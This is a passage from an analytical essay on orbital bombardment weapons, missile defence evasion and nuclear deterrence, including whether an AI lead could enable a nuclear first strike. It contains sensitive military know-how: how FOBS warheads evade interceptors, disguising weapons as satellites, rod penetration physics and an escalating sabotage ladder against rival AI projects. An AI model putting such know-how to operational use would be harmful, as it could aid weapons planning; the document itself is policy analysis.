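For nuclear weapons, the fullest recent version of this argument is the paper that Wright and Fetter submitted to *Science and Global Security* in November 2026. They conclude that FOBS "do not represent a game-changing advance in technology or capability". The technology is old, since several countries have been putting objects into orbit and bringing them back for decades. To judge the capability, they ask what an attacker would want FOBS for and how well an ordinary missile would do the same job.

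They examine two uses of FOBS and are sceptical mainly about the first, getting warheads past missile defences, which is the reason people most often give for building it. They are more worried about the second, a surprise attack on a country's leaders, because a FOBS disguised as a satellite launch might give only a few minutes' warning.

### One missile, two paths

Wright and Fetter simulate the flight of a warhead under gravity, air resistance and rocket thrust, and compare what one missile could do on a ballistic path and in a 120 km orbit. Their missile resembles the Minuteman III, the American ICBM, and their warhead weighs 200 kg. On a ballistic path of 10,000 km, the missile can carry 900 kg, enough by weight for four warheads. It can put only 510 kg into orbit, and that must include a rocket to bring each warhead down, so it can carry only one or two.

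FOBS is faster, but an ordinary missile can make up most of the difference by flying a flatter arc, known as a depressed trajectory. From Vypolzovo to Washington, this would take about 21 minutes, only two and a half minutes longer than FOBS. The missile would keep about 80 percent of its normal payload, compared with 45 percent for FOBS, which must use part of that for the deorbit rocket. However, the warhead would climb to about 300 km on this path, too high to fly under American interceptors.

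An attacker might also need a new warhead. A warhead descending from orbit usually takes a longer path through the air than one on a standard ballistic trajectory, so it absorbs more heat. Wright and Fetter estimate that each square metre of its surface would absorb 360 to 450 megajoules, compared with 220 on a 10,000 km ballistic flight, and that the intense heating would last 34 to 150 seconds rather than 17. Designers could add shielding, but they would probably want to test it, and the United States would probably notice the test. A government that thought it had few other options might still rely on an untested warhead.

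### Getting past the interceptors

The American defence against long-range missiles is called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. The Strategist's *Can US missile-defence systems handle China’s new missiles?* (2021), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. The radars that guide them are in Alaska, California, Greenland and Britain, because an attack is expected to come over the Arctic.

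A warhead that came over the South Pole would avoid these radars and stay out of range of the interceptors in Alaska. But satellites and the Florida radar have removed most of the surprise, and the US Navy could move ships carrying SM-3 interceptors into the warhead's path. (The United States built two more south-facing radars in the 1980s, in Georgia and Texas, but switched them off in 1995, so the southern approach cannot have worried it much by then.)

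An attacker doesn't need the southern route, because American interceptors could not hit a warhead orbiting at 120 km even if it flew over the Arctic, in view of the northern radars. The interceptor releases a "kill vehicle", which finds the warhead by its heat and rams it. At 120 km there is still a little air, and the kill vehicle flies so fast that the air heats it and blinds its infrared sensor.

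Other American interceptors work at different heights, but none of them offers a good answer to a warhead in such a low orbit.

| Interceptor | Where it works | Problem against a FOBS warhead at 120 km |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-Based Interceptor | Above the atmosphere | Air heats and blinds its sensor |
| SM-3, fired from ships | Above the atmosphere | The same |
| THAAD | Heights that include 120 km | The warhead is much faster than the missiles THAAD was built to stop |
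| PAC-3 and SM-6 | Inside the atmosphere, near the target | They may get a shot only if the warhead has slowed too much |

Wright and Fetter estimate that a warhead should still be moving faster than about 2 km/s when it is 5 km above the ground to be safe from PAC-3 and SM-6 interceptors. A warhead that can't use lift needs a deorbit burn of about 1.5 km/s to arrive that fast. One that can use lift to steepen its dive needs a burn of 0.5 km/s or less. This takes a smaller rocket, so the missile in their example can carry two warheads instead of one.

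FOBS would therefore get past today's defences, but at the expense of payload. Wright and Fetter offer a simple rule for judging whether this is worthwhile. If every FOBS warhead gets through, but the missile could have carried three times as many warheads on a ballistic path, FOBS delivers more only if fewer than a third of the ballistic warheads would have got through. If the missile could have carried twice as many, the threshold is a half.

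### Other ways to do the same job

By that rule FOBS looks like a poor choice today, because the sceptics expect most ballistic warheads to get through missile defences. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a decoy balloon can travel alongside a warhead and look much like it. Wright and Fetter argue that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also build such countermeasures. Evading defences was harder in the 1960s, when interceptors carried nuclear warheads and could destroy anything within several kilometres.

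A larger salvo is an even simpler answer. The United States designed its system to stop a few missiles from North Korea. The system has 44 interceptors, so even if each one hit a different warhead, a forty-fifth would get through. China already has far more than 45 warheads, and its force is growing.

Submarines can also fire from unexpected directions, though this helps Russia more than China. China's Type 094 submarines are noisy and have to pass through a few well-known straits to reach the open Pacific, according to *China’s New Hypersonic Capability* from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. RUSI doubted that they would survive if American forces hunted them in a war. A submarine that approached the American coast to shorten its missiles' flight would be in still more danger.

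Hypersonic glide vehicles are another alternative. They can fly too low for interceptors that work above the atmosphere, and an ordinary missile can launch them without putting anything into orbit. Russia's Avangard, which Putin announced in the same 2018 speech as Sarmat, is one example.

### Why China might want it anyway

Even if decoys are very effective, China may have reason to want FOBS, because decoys can all fail together. A rule based on averages doesn't account for this risk.

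Suppose a country has ten missiles, each carrying four warheads and some decoys. If the decoys work, all 40 warheads get through. If the defender learns to tell decoys from warheads, and has enough interceptors, none do. Now suppose the country turns two of the missiles into FOBS with two warheads each. It can then deliver 36 warheads if the decoys work and four if they fail. A nervous government might accept the smaller maximum to be sure of delivering those four.

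RUSI cites modelling in which China, caught by a surprise attack, had only a 10 percent chance of retaliating effectively against at least three American cities. Its older silo missiles were vulnerable, and its mobile missiles were safer only if crews had already dispersed them. Better American sensors could have reduced the chance further. RUSI sees FOBS, new silos and missiles with several warheads as parts of a broader Chinese effort to make retaliation certain.

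Tracy (2021), in *De-hyping China's Missile Test* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, also thought China might want a hedge against better American defences, but considered such improvements unlikely. The United States has since begun Golden Dome, which gives Chinese planners a better reason to hedge than they had in 2021. But China's missile force is growing, and a country with hundreds more ICBMs has less need of a hedge.

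FOBS also has some value as a demonstration. American officials may doubt that Chinese decoys work, but they can watch a FOBS test and see that the vehicle flies too low for their interceptors. Wright and Fetter suggest that a country confident in its decoys might test FOBS for this reason alone.

In both roles, FOBS protects China's ability to retaliate and leaves the nuclear balance roughly unchanged. Like Wright and Fetter, Tracy argues that weapons able to bypass American defences would be stabilising if those defences ever became effective.

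### The argument over the 2021 test

When news of China's test broke, some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Tracy replied within a week that neither the orbital delivery system nor the hypersonic glider was new. The Soviet Union had fielded FOBS half a century earlier, and the first design for a hypersonic glider dates from the late 1930s. In the 1960s the United States spent more than $5 billion, in 2021 money, on a hypersonic vehicle called Dyna-Soar, then cancelled it because nobody could find a practical use for it.

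China's interest should not have been a surprise either. China had displayed a missile with a hypersonic glider at a parade in 2019, and the US Air Force Secretary had spoken publicly about Chinese FOBS the month before the story broke.

Tracy acknowledges that old technology can still be useful. The more important claim is that China gained little because its existing ICBMs could already get past American defences. This holds even if China was telling the truth about testing a spacecraft. *China's hypersonic weapon test no cause for panic, experts say* quotes a policy analysis that made the same point, that the nuclear balance was unchanged "either way".

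The Heritage Foundation's *China’s Test of an Orbital Hypersonic Missile Is a Big Deal* (2021) answered Tracy four days later. It argued that American defences could not have provoked the test, because the United States had made only minor upgrades to them in a decade. It also quoted Senator Deb Fischer, who doubted that any country would invest in a system it thought had no value. Its most serious argument was that China might be able to use orbital weapons to disarm the United States by surprise. The United States can detect and track ordinary missiles well enough to organise retaliation before they land, but it might lose track of a weapon in orbit or not know that it was a weapon. A glider released from orbit could then fly low and manoeuvre around the remaining radars.

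The first two points are fairly weak. A new missile takes years to develop, so planners have to consider the defences they may face later, and The Strategist suggested that China was worried about this kind of expansion. Fischer is right that China probably saw some value in the system, but insurance against future defences could have been a sensible reason to build FOBS even if it gave China no new ability to win a nuclear war.

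The argument that orbital weapons could reduce warning is harder to dismiss. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) also judged that a low, manoeuvring weapon could evade defences and early warning better than a ballistic missile, and noted that the test reportedly surprised American officials. But the glider makes a surprise attack slower, even though many people found it the most alarming part of the test.

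Wright and Fetter consider a glider that comes down from orbit. It loses more than 1 km/s pulling out of its dive at a height of about 50 km, so it starts to glide at 6.5 km/s or less. It could then travel more than 6,000 km, or turn up to about 1,400 km to one side, but gliding the full distance would take over 20 minutes. The long heating would also require heavy protection, and that extra weight would have to be launched into orbit. The glider would have to start diving at its target before its speed fell below about 3 km/s, or short-range defences might hit it. They conclude that launching a glider this way "does not make sense". An attacker who wanted to strike quickly would do better with a plain warhead, and one who wanted a glider could usually put it on an ordinary missile.

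This is a good reason to think the combination is a poor weapon for surprise. China might still build one, since governments sometimes buy poor weapons, and a glider's ability to turn would leave the defender unsure of the target. Wright and Fetter, though sceptics, share Heritage's fear that a weapon could be mistaken for a satellite, and that danger doesn't depend on a glider.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the weapon is meant for retaliation or a first strike. RUSI took the wide miss as a sign that it was meant for cities, and so for retaliation, but later versions could be more accurate. RUSI also quotes an assessment that the Soviet FOBS was better suited to a first strike on "soft" targets, such as bomber bases and government centres, which take less accuracy to destroy than a silo.

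The sceptics have said least about the object that the glider reportedly released in flight. Tracy wrote before that report appeared, and Wright and Fetter don't discuss it. A decoy, or a missile meant to attack defences, might help a glider survive the last part of its flight, where they think it is most vulnerable, but a discarded part would add nothing. Without knowing which it was, it is hard to judge how worrying this part of the test is.

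The sceptics have the stronger argument on the main question, which is whether China gained a way past American defences that it needed. The Strategist took a sensible middle position at the time, arguing that FOBS did not fundamentally change nuclear stability but was "not unimportant or irrelevant either".

### Conventional weapons and the RAND comparison

Decoys and interceptors matter less for the conventional weapons that Hochberg and the PODS companies want. For these weapons, sceptics ask whether a missile, a submarine or an aircraft could deliver the same bomb more easily. Spacy (1999), in *Does the United States Need Space-Based Weapons?*, complained that people debated putting weapons in space without first asking what those weapons could do that other weapons could not.

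The most detailed answer came from RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. *Space Weapons Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) took no side on whether to build orbital weapons, but its comparison with missiles weakens the case for them. It found that a long-range ballistic missile could deliver a conventional weapon about as quickly as a satellite could, with equal or less effort. About five or six weapons would have to be in orbit to keep one within reach of a target, whereas a missile on the ground needs no such spares.

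They also estimated that delivering each tonne of a kinetic weapon takes roughly 16 to 40 tonnes of rocket for a liquid-fuel ballistic missile and 55 to 140 tonnes for a weapon kept in a circular orbit. The comparison with aircraft is more favourable to orbital weapons, because by one account the 1991 Gulf War took 40 tonnes of fuel for every tonne of bombs dropped.

Preston and colleagues at RAND thought the main argument against using ballistic missiles was that an opponent might mistake them for nuclear ones, but that governments could solve this. They argued that the B-52 bomber and the Tomahawk cruise missile had both switched from nuclear to conventional weapons without causing such confusion, and that a conventional missile could have its own bases and a distinctive design. They were probably too optimistic, as Congress's later refusal to pay for conventional Trident missiles suggests.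 That refusal counts in favour of orbital weapons, although a purpose-built conventional missile kept away from nuclear forces would be easier to distinguish from a nuclear missile than a converted Trident would.

RAND also saw more value in orbital weapons for countries other than the United States. A country without a global navy and air force might find them an economical way to strike far from home, and a few dozen kinetic weapons could threaten American aircraft carriers. Spacy similarly worried that the United States has the least to gain, because it can already strike almost anywhere, and that its expensive early research would make the weapons cheaper for everyone who copied them.

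### What cheaper launches change

Some of RAND's conclusions depended on the launch prices of the time. Preston and colleagues called launching "notoriously expensive" and saw no near-term prospect of a commercial system that could carry large loads to orbit and back cheaply. They therefore expected orbital weapons to be small and precise, and to be used only against valuable targets, such as groups of armoured vehicles. A later report, covered by SpaceNews, found that kinetic weapons in orbit would be substantially more expensive than alternatives on land or at sea.

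Launching has become much cheaper since RAND's study. *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (Choi, 2026) reports on a study of 4,405 launches, which found that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025 (in 2024 dollars). The drop since RAND's study is smaller, perhaps 60 percent if the older big rockets cost around $10,000 per kilogram. If the trend continues, the researchers expect an average of $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040, though they warn that space debris, a SpaceX monopoly or national rivalry could slow the decline.

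At the 2025 average launch price, an orbital weapon weighing 500 kg, including its heat shield and rocket, would cost about $1.9 million to launch, and the six needed to keep one within reach would cost $11.6 million. At $300 per kilogram, all six would cost $900,000 to launch, less than half the price of one Tomahawk. RAND's reasons for reserving such weapons for valuable targets would then depend on the price of the weapon itself, and much less on the cost of launching it.

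RAND's comparison with ballistic missiles is stronger, because even if launch prices fall, reaching orbit will still take extra effort and a country will still need spare weapons there. Cheap reusable rockets would also help ballistic missiles, and RAND had suggested a reusable vehicle as one way to make a conventional missile look different from a nuclear one. If launches become cheap enough, a rich country might decide that it can afford orbital weapons, but it would still have to explain what benefit justified the extra expense.

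## The case that orbital weapons and advanced AI together endanger deterrence

Orbital weapons can frighten the countries they fly over even if they add little to their owner's strength. People who think these weapons are dangerous often accept that missiles can already destroy the same targets. They worry more about what a rival would have to assume about an object overhead and how the rival might respond.

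People who hold this view make two arguments, and only the second depends on AI. The first is that nobody on the ground can tell what an orbiting object carries or when its owner will use it, so a cautious government has to prepare for the worst. The second is that a country with a large lead in AI could build enough sensors, weapons and interceptors to destroy a rival's nuclear forces and survive retaliation.

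### What a rival has to assume

*China's Hypersonic Weapons* (2022), a commentary by Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation for RSIS, a Singapore research institute, states the ambiguity argument most clearly. Cheng warned that FOBS could make every satellite a possible nuclear weapon and every launch into orbit a possible attack. A country that launches several rockets during a crisis may be adding communications and surveillance satellites, which would be sensible, or it may be putting warheads into orbit. Its rival would see much the same thing in both cases.

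A weapon already in orbit is harder still to interpret. A satellite in a near-polar orbit passes near any large country several times a day. A pass that ends in an attack looks like the thousands of routine passes before it until the deorbit burn. The weapon can also arrive from a direction that the defender's radars don't face.

In *Orbital hypersonic delivery systems threaten strategic stability*, Gupta (2023) suggested that a country could place weapons in orbit years ahead and hide them among other spacecraft. About 5,500 satellites were in orbit in spring 2022, and forecasters expected another 58,000 by 2030. Gupta doubted that tracking companies could keep up. Even perfect tracking would show only where a satellite was, not what it carried, which is what the defender mostly needs to know.

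A promise that the payload is conventional would help only if the rival believed it. A PODS capsule might carry 500 kg, more than twice the weight of the nuclear warhead in Wright and Fetter's calculations. Moscow would have some reason to believe a German promise, because Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, but much less reason to believe an American one.

Even a believable promise might not be enough. *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (2025) finds that American hypersonic weapons, if they become as accurate as their designers intend, could destroy missile silos about as well as nuclear-armed ballistic missiles can. The study covers weapons that fly through the atmosphere, and nobody has shown that a weapon launched from orbit could be as accurate. If it could, Russia or China would have to treat a conventional arsenal in orbit as a threat to its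 nuclear forces.

A government that cannot tell whether an incoming strike is nuclear may mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one and start a nuclear war. It may also assume a nuclear strike is conventional and lose the weapons it meant to retaliate with. It will probably try to avoid having to guess by keeping more missiles ready to fire, which makes its rivals nervous.

### How much of this danger is new

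Governments already tolerate a good deal of ambiguity. Bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and governments don't go on alert each time a foreign satellite passes. Satellites have also made deterrence more stable. Stein describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used them to watch each other's nuclear forces, which allowed the two countries to agree on limits in the 1970s.

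The Soviet FOBS is also a partial counterexample. Cheng wrote that both superpowers gave up such systems to improve stability in a crisis, but the Soviet regiment was on duty for more than 13 years without causing a war. However, it was a small force in silos at a known site, so its history is weak evidence about the effects of weapons hidden among thousands of satellites.

Some claims about speed are exaggerated. Hays (2025), in *Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space*, writes that hypersonic systems compress decisions "to mere seconds", but even the fast descent that Wright and Fetter calculated takes 2.7 minutes. Gupta thought a glider released from orbit would reach its target sooner than both ICBMs and ordinary gliders, but Wright and Fetter's calculations suggest otherwise.

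In a comment under Gupta's article, a reader, Rob Goldston, raised the sceptics' more basic objection that FOBS leaves China and the United States as vulnerable to each other as before. He added that China fears the United States could strike first and then use its missile defences to intercept a "ragged" response.

I think the objection is right about the overall nuclear balance, but it doesn't remove the danger of a mistake. The Deep Cuts Commission (2024), a group of German, Russian and American arms control specialists, judged that hypersonic gliders should not make nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack, but that they could create new ways for a conflict to escalate by accident. The same is probably true of FOBS. Weapons kept in orbit are more worrying, because the defender may never see a launch that looks like an attack.

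### A first strike built by AI

As Goldston described it, China fears that the United States could destroy most of China's missiles and shoot down the rest. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale, a research fellow at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, asks whether advanced AI could make such an attack possible. Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China has pulled well ahead of the other in AI. The leading country's systems must be able to handle most office work and programming and greatly speed up engineering, but they don't have to be superintelligent.

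In the version he thinks most feasible, the attack comes in peacetime and without warning. Most of the victim's weapons are then at places its rivals know about: silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of its mobile launchers. Only a few submarines are hidden at sea.

1. AI makes weapons and space systems much cheaper and quicker to develop. This needs a large lead over the rival, and factories that can turn new designs into thousands of reliable machines.
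2. Sensors find the hidden forces. This needs several kinds of sensor, working together, to locate nearly every submarine at sea and any mobile launchers that have left their garrisons.
3. The first weapons arrive before the victim can launch its own. This needs very short warning or a disrupted command system, and months of preparation that nobody notices.
4. Precise weapons destroy the missiles, submarines and bombers. This needs enough accurate warheads for all the targets.
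5. Defences, many of them in orbit, stop whatever the victim still manages to launch. This needs a great many cheap interceptors, including enough to deal with several missiles fired from one place.

The first step matters most because expense, more than physics, has kept the others out of reach, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). The paper explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is unsustainable. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the country buying missiles can't keep up.

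His evidence that AI could cut costs by this much includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. AI might do much of this work. But even if all of these costs fell to zero, the companies' total costs would fall only by a factor of about two or three. To get a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building and launching the rockets, which includes welding, assembly and materials.

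Pimpale's partial answer is that component prices also largely reflect engineering costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold cost reduction is therefore possible, but the accounts don't show that it is likely.

Manufacturing may also be harder to speed up than design. Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty in his argument, because much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down.

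The fourth step partly concerns what leaders would be willing to do. The explosive power needed to destroy a silo rises roughly with the cube of the warhead's miss distance, so better guidance allows much smaller bombs. Pimpale estimates that a typical miss of 50 metres would require 5 kilotons, while a miss of 10 to 15 metres would require only 0.3 kilotons.

He cites a 1986 study that estimated fallout from half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He thinks very small warheads might reduce the toll to tens of thousands, and he worries that leaders would find such an attack easier to contemplate. However, his estimate covers only the silos. Bomber bases tend to be closer to cities, and the 1986 study estimated that attacks on them would immediately kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million people. Smaller warheads would reduce this number too, but a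 complete attack would kill more people than the figure for silos suggests.

### Where orbital strike fits in

Orbital bombardment is one way to carry out the third step, but Pimpale doesn't rely on it. He expects submarine missiles on low trajectories to carry out much of the early attack, along with cruise missiles and perhaps bombers. The number of targets helps explain why. He cites a 2006 study by Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, who counted 799 places that the United States would have to hit in Russia and calculated that it would need 2,890 warheads. The 60 FOBS that DIA expects China to have in 2035 could begin such an attack but not carry out most of it.

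Pimpale describes two ways to put many more weapons into orbit. A country could fill a large satellite with nuclear warheads and call it a space data centre, or it could load hundreds of warheads onto a heavy rocket and disguise a FOBS attack as an ordinary launch. Both plans depend on secrecy. A hidden weapon cannot deter anyone, so a government that discovered one would assume its owner was planning a surprise attack.

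The fifth step creates a problem for the whole argument because it needs a huge network of interceptors, which nobody could hide. A rival that saw the network going up would probably send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, so the attacker would lose the easy peacetime targets. Pimpale recognises that the defences suit an open build-up better than a secret one, but suggests that faster research might keep the attacker ahead of the rival's countermeasures.

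An attacker might get around the problem by hiding strike weapons among the interceptors. Pimpale assumes that each interceptor would weigh about a tonne, most of it propellant, so a 200 kg nuclear warhead could plausibly fit inside a similar spacecraft. A rival would have to consider this possibility even if no one tried it. AI would then have strengthened the ambiguity argument by making large constellations affordable.

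Pimpale also suggests using orbital weapons against submarines that escape the first attack. A submarine reveals its position when it fires, so a weapon overhead could destroy it after only one or two launches. That seems optimistic, because a submarine can fire about one missile a minute. Even if the weapon were in exactly the right place and someone ordered it down immediately, three missiles would be on their way before it completed its 2.7-minute descent.

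### The last four warheads

The attack can fail at any step, and even a very successful one may leave the victim with enough warheads to retaliate. Suppose the victim has 400 warheads. If the attacker destroys 95 percent of them and its defences stop 80 percent of the remaining 20, four still get through. Each could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city.

| Destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Arrive if defences stop 50% | Arrive if defences stop 80% | Arrive if defences stop 95% |
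|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 99% | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These are averages, but an attacker would care about the chance of escaping without a single hit. If each of the 20 warheads independently has an 80 percent chance of being stopped, the chance that none arrives is only about 1 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20, the defences would need about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one.

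In practice the failures would probably come in groups, because one submarine might carry ten missiles with eight warheads each. If the attacker missed only that submarine, 80 warheads would remain, and 16 would get through the same defences. If the victim's decoys worked, the defences might stop almost nothing.

The table also shows why the steps are less separate than they appear in the list. An attacker with excellent defences can still succeed if it misses more missiles on the ground, and one that finds nearly all of them can manage with worse defences. But all five steps depend on the same lead in AI, so disappointing progress in AI could weaken them all.

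Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment think attackers will remain unable to gain the necessary confidence. The summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, lists cheap responses such as decoys, tunnels and moving at night, and notes that deep bunkers and orders given in advance make it hard to prevent retaliation by killing leaders. Their best point is that an attacker could practise each part of a first strike but couldn't test whether the parts worked together without launching a real one.

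Four warheads might not be enough to deter an attacker that expected its victim to negotiate. A president who had lost almost everything except the cities would know that the attacker still had hundreds of warheads aimed at them, and Pimpale thinks a leader in that position might negotiate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* includes a slower version of this among its routes past a nuclear deterrent, in which the attacker advances in steps so small that none seems to justify nuclear war. Relying on either approach would be an enormous gamble, because the attacker would have to predict the decision of people it had just attacked.

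### Fear of an attack that may never work

The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, but its rival becomes dangerous once it has even moderate doubts about its own survival. The rival can't know which row of the table describes its situation. It sees new sensors and interceptors being deployed and hears that AI is improving quickly, but it has to guess how well they will all work together.

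A threatened country's simplest response is to build more weapons. In the example, if the country doubled its arsenal to 800 warheads and the attacker could still destroy only 380, it would have 420 left and could expect 84 to get through. Pimpale thinks this would work in the short term but would eventually become too expensive if the attacker's costs kept falling.

The other responses leave less time to correct a mistake. Pimpale expects frightened governments to allow less time for decisions and to rely more on launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. He also expects them to threaten each other's satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who doubt that AI will end deterrence, said in an interview with Rodriguez that it could still lead to arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

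Governments have reacted to much smaller changes. When the United States deployed a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea, officially to defend against North Korea, China objected strongly that it might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. Stein sees China's work on orbital bombardment as a similar reaction to defences that the United States might one day put in space. On this view, the United States has to worry about ambiguous objects in orbit partly because of its own interceptors.

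### Superweapons and preventive attack

A government that expects to lose its deterrent might also attack while it still has one. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive one, which a government launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to either. A government that is falling further behind in AI might attack preventively, and one that sees an ambiguous launch during a crisis might attack pre-emptively.

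Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, develop the preventive version. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up every kind of military research and might produce a "superweapon". One kind would let a country dominate its rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrents. A cyberweapon able to destroy a whole country's infrastructure might do this. Another kind would upset the nuclear balance itself. Their examples of this kind include sensors that reveal submarines and missile defences that block retaliation, much as in Pimpale's argument, but not orbital bombardment.

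Respectable people have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that the temptation to attack is real but that governments can resist it.

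Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a threatening AI project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A government would start with espionage and then secretly damage an AI model's training. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from seeking a monopoly, and they consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary".

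Pimpale is less confident that sabotage would be enough. He thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leading country by some months, but probably would not stop it. Physical attacks are hard to time, because destroying data centres makes it harder to train new models, but a country can run its existing models on fairly little hardware. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may therefore act too late, but acting early means risking a war over something that may never happen.

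### Would orbital strike help against data centres?

Orbital weapons would add very little to an attack on a data centre. A large data centre is fixed, fairly soft and takes years to build. Training a model takes months, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by hitting the building in ten minutes instead of a few hours. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so an attacker willing to use force doesn't need orbital weapons to get past the defences either. Sabotage also has the advantage that the victim may not know who did it, or even that anyone did.

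A country without submarines or bombers near its rival might still want the reach of orbital weapons. Burying data centres could also make an attacker want a weapon that can hit underground targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think building them underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

These gains are modest, and an attack from orbit would be unusually easy to misread. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and Pimpale warns that the United States could mistake a conventional missile heading there for a decapitation strike. He recommends putting large data centres in remote places, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. That should make an ordinary missile attack easier to interpret, but it would help less with an orbital weapon, because its target stays uncertain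 for longer.

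## How much force a strike from orbit delivers, how fast and at what cost

Whether orbital weapons are worth having or fearing depends a good deal on how hard they would hit, how quickly they would arrive, and how much a useful number of them would cost. Publicly known physics and published prices are enough for rough answers.

### The energy of a falling rod

A moving object has kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed:

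E = ½mv²

A kilogram of TNT releases 4.184 million joules. A kilogram of any material has that much kinetic energy when it moves at √(2 × 4,184,000) metres per second, or about 2.89 km/s.

The tungsten rod described in popular accounts is 6.1 metres long and 0.3 metres across. Tungsten weighs 19,250 kg per cubic metre, so the rod weighs about 8.3 tonnes, a little less than the nine tonnes that writers often quote. In most accounts it lands at about 3 km/s. At that speed it carries 37 billion joules, equal to about 9 tonnes of TNT.

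| Speed at impact | TNT equivalent of each kilogram | TNT equivalent of the whole rod |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | 0.12 kg | 1 tonne |
| 2 km/s | 0.48 kg | 4 tonnes |
| 3 km/s | 1.1 kg | 9 tonnes |
| 5 km/s | 3 kg | 25 tonnes |
| 7.8 km/s (speed in low orbit) | 7.3 kg | 60 tonnes |

Aircraft can already deliver as much force as the rod's nine tonnes of TNT. The American MOAB bomb weighs 9.8 tonnes and has the force of about 11 tonnes of TNT. The low-yield nuclear warhead on some American submarine missiles has a reported force of about 5,000 tonnes, more than 500 times that of the rod. The last nuclear weapon comparable to the rod was the Davy Crockett, a tiny battlefield warhead of the 1960s with a force of about 20 tonnes.

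Smaller weapons are even less impressive. *Space Rods* (Harris and Toomey, 2022), written by a physicist and a Coast Guard officer for a journal on military space policy, considers a one-tonne weapon with no explosive. Harris and Toomey expect it to hit the ground from low orbit at 2.2 to 2.8 km/s, a speed similar to a hypersonic glide vehicle's, with the energy of roughly 600 to 900 kg of TNT. By comparison, a Tomahawk cruise missile has a 450 kg warhead.

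### What a rod would be good for

A bomb throws its energy out in all directions, whereas a rod drives nearly all of it downward. During a very fast impact, the tip of the rod and the material in front of it both behave rather like liquids, and the rod wears away from the front as it goes in. It stops when it has used itself up. The depth of the hole therefore depends mainly on the rod's length and on how dense it is compared with the target:

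depth ≈ length × √(density of rod / density of target)

Preston and colleagues at RAND estimate that a tungsten rod one metre long would penetrate about 1.5 metres of steel or almost 3 metres of stone. At the same ratio of depth to length, the 6.1-metre rod would penetrate about 17 metres of stone. In a 2022 blog post on Starship as a weapon, Vernon repeats the popular claim that such a rod could penetrate "hundreds of feet underground". Even two hundred feet is 61 metres, more than three times the depth calculated from the RAND figures.

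Going faster doesn't solve this. Harris and Toomey cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that weapons meant to reach bunkers penetrate best at about 1 km/s, a speed a strong casing can survive intact. At that speed the big rod would have the energy of only one tonne of TNT, so no single speed gives both the deepest hole and the biggest impact. A slower weapon could carry explosives to make up the difference, but it would then be a bunker-busting bomb delivered from space.

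Because the damage is narrow and directed downward, RAND considers rods suitable for targets such as missile silos, hardened aircraft shelters, tall buildings, large ships, fuel tanks and ammunition bunkers. In the last few of these, the rod might also set off whatever is inside. RAND rules out runways, deeply buried bunkers and long, low buildings, and says that bridges would take several rods because one might miss the parts that matter. Vernon, by contrast, thinks tungsten rods have an advantage against bunkers and runways. RAND's view is better supported for bunkers. For runways, the answer depends on the rod's size. RAND had in mind rods of about 100 kg, which would leave small holes, while an 8-tonne rod would leave a single sizeable crater.

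### What the air does

In low orbit, the rod has nearly seven times the energy that it has at 3 km/s. The atmosphere takes away the rest.

The air above each square metre of ground weighs about 10 tonnes. The big rod's cross-section is 0.07 square metres, so on a vertical path it would meet only about 0.7 tonnes of air, a small fraction of its own weight. If it comes in at 10 degrees to the horizontal, its path through the air is almost six times as long, and it meets about 4 tonnes. A small rod meets more air relative to its weight, and RAND's 100 kg example meets more than its own weight of air even when it falls straight down. A sharp nose greatly reduces drag by pushing the air aside gently.

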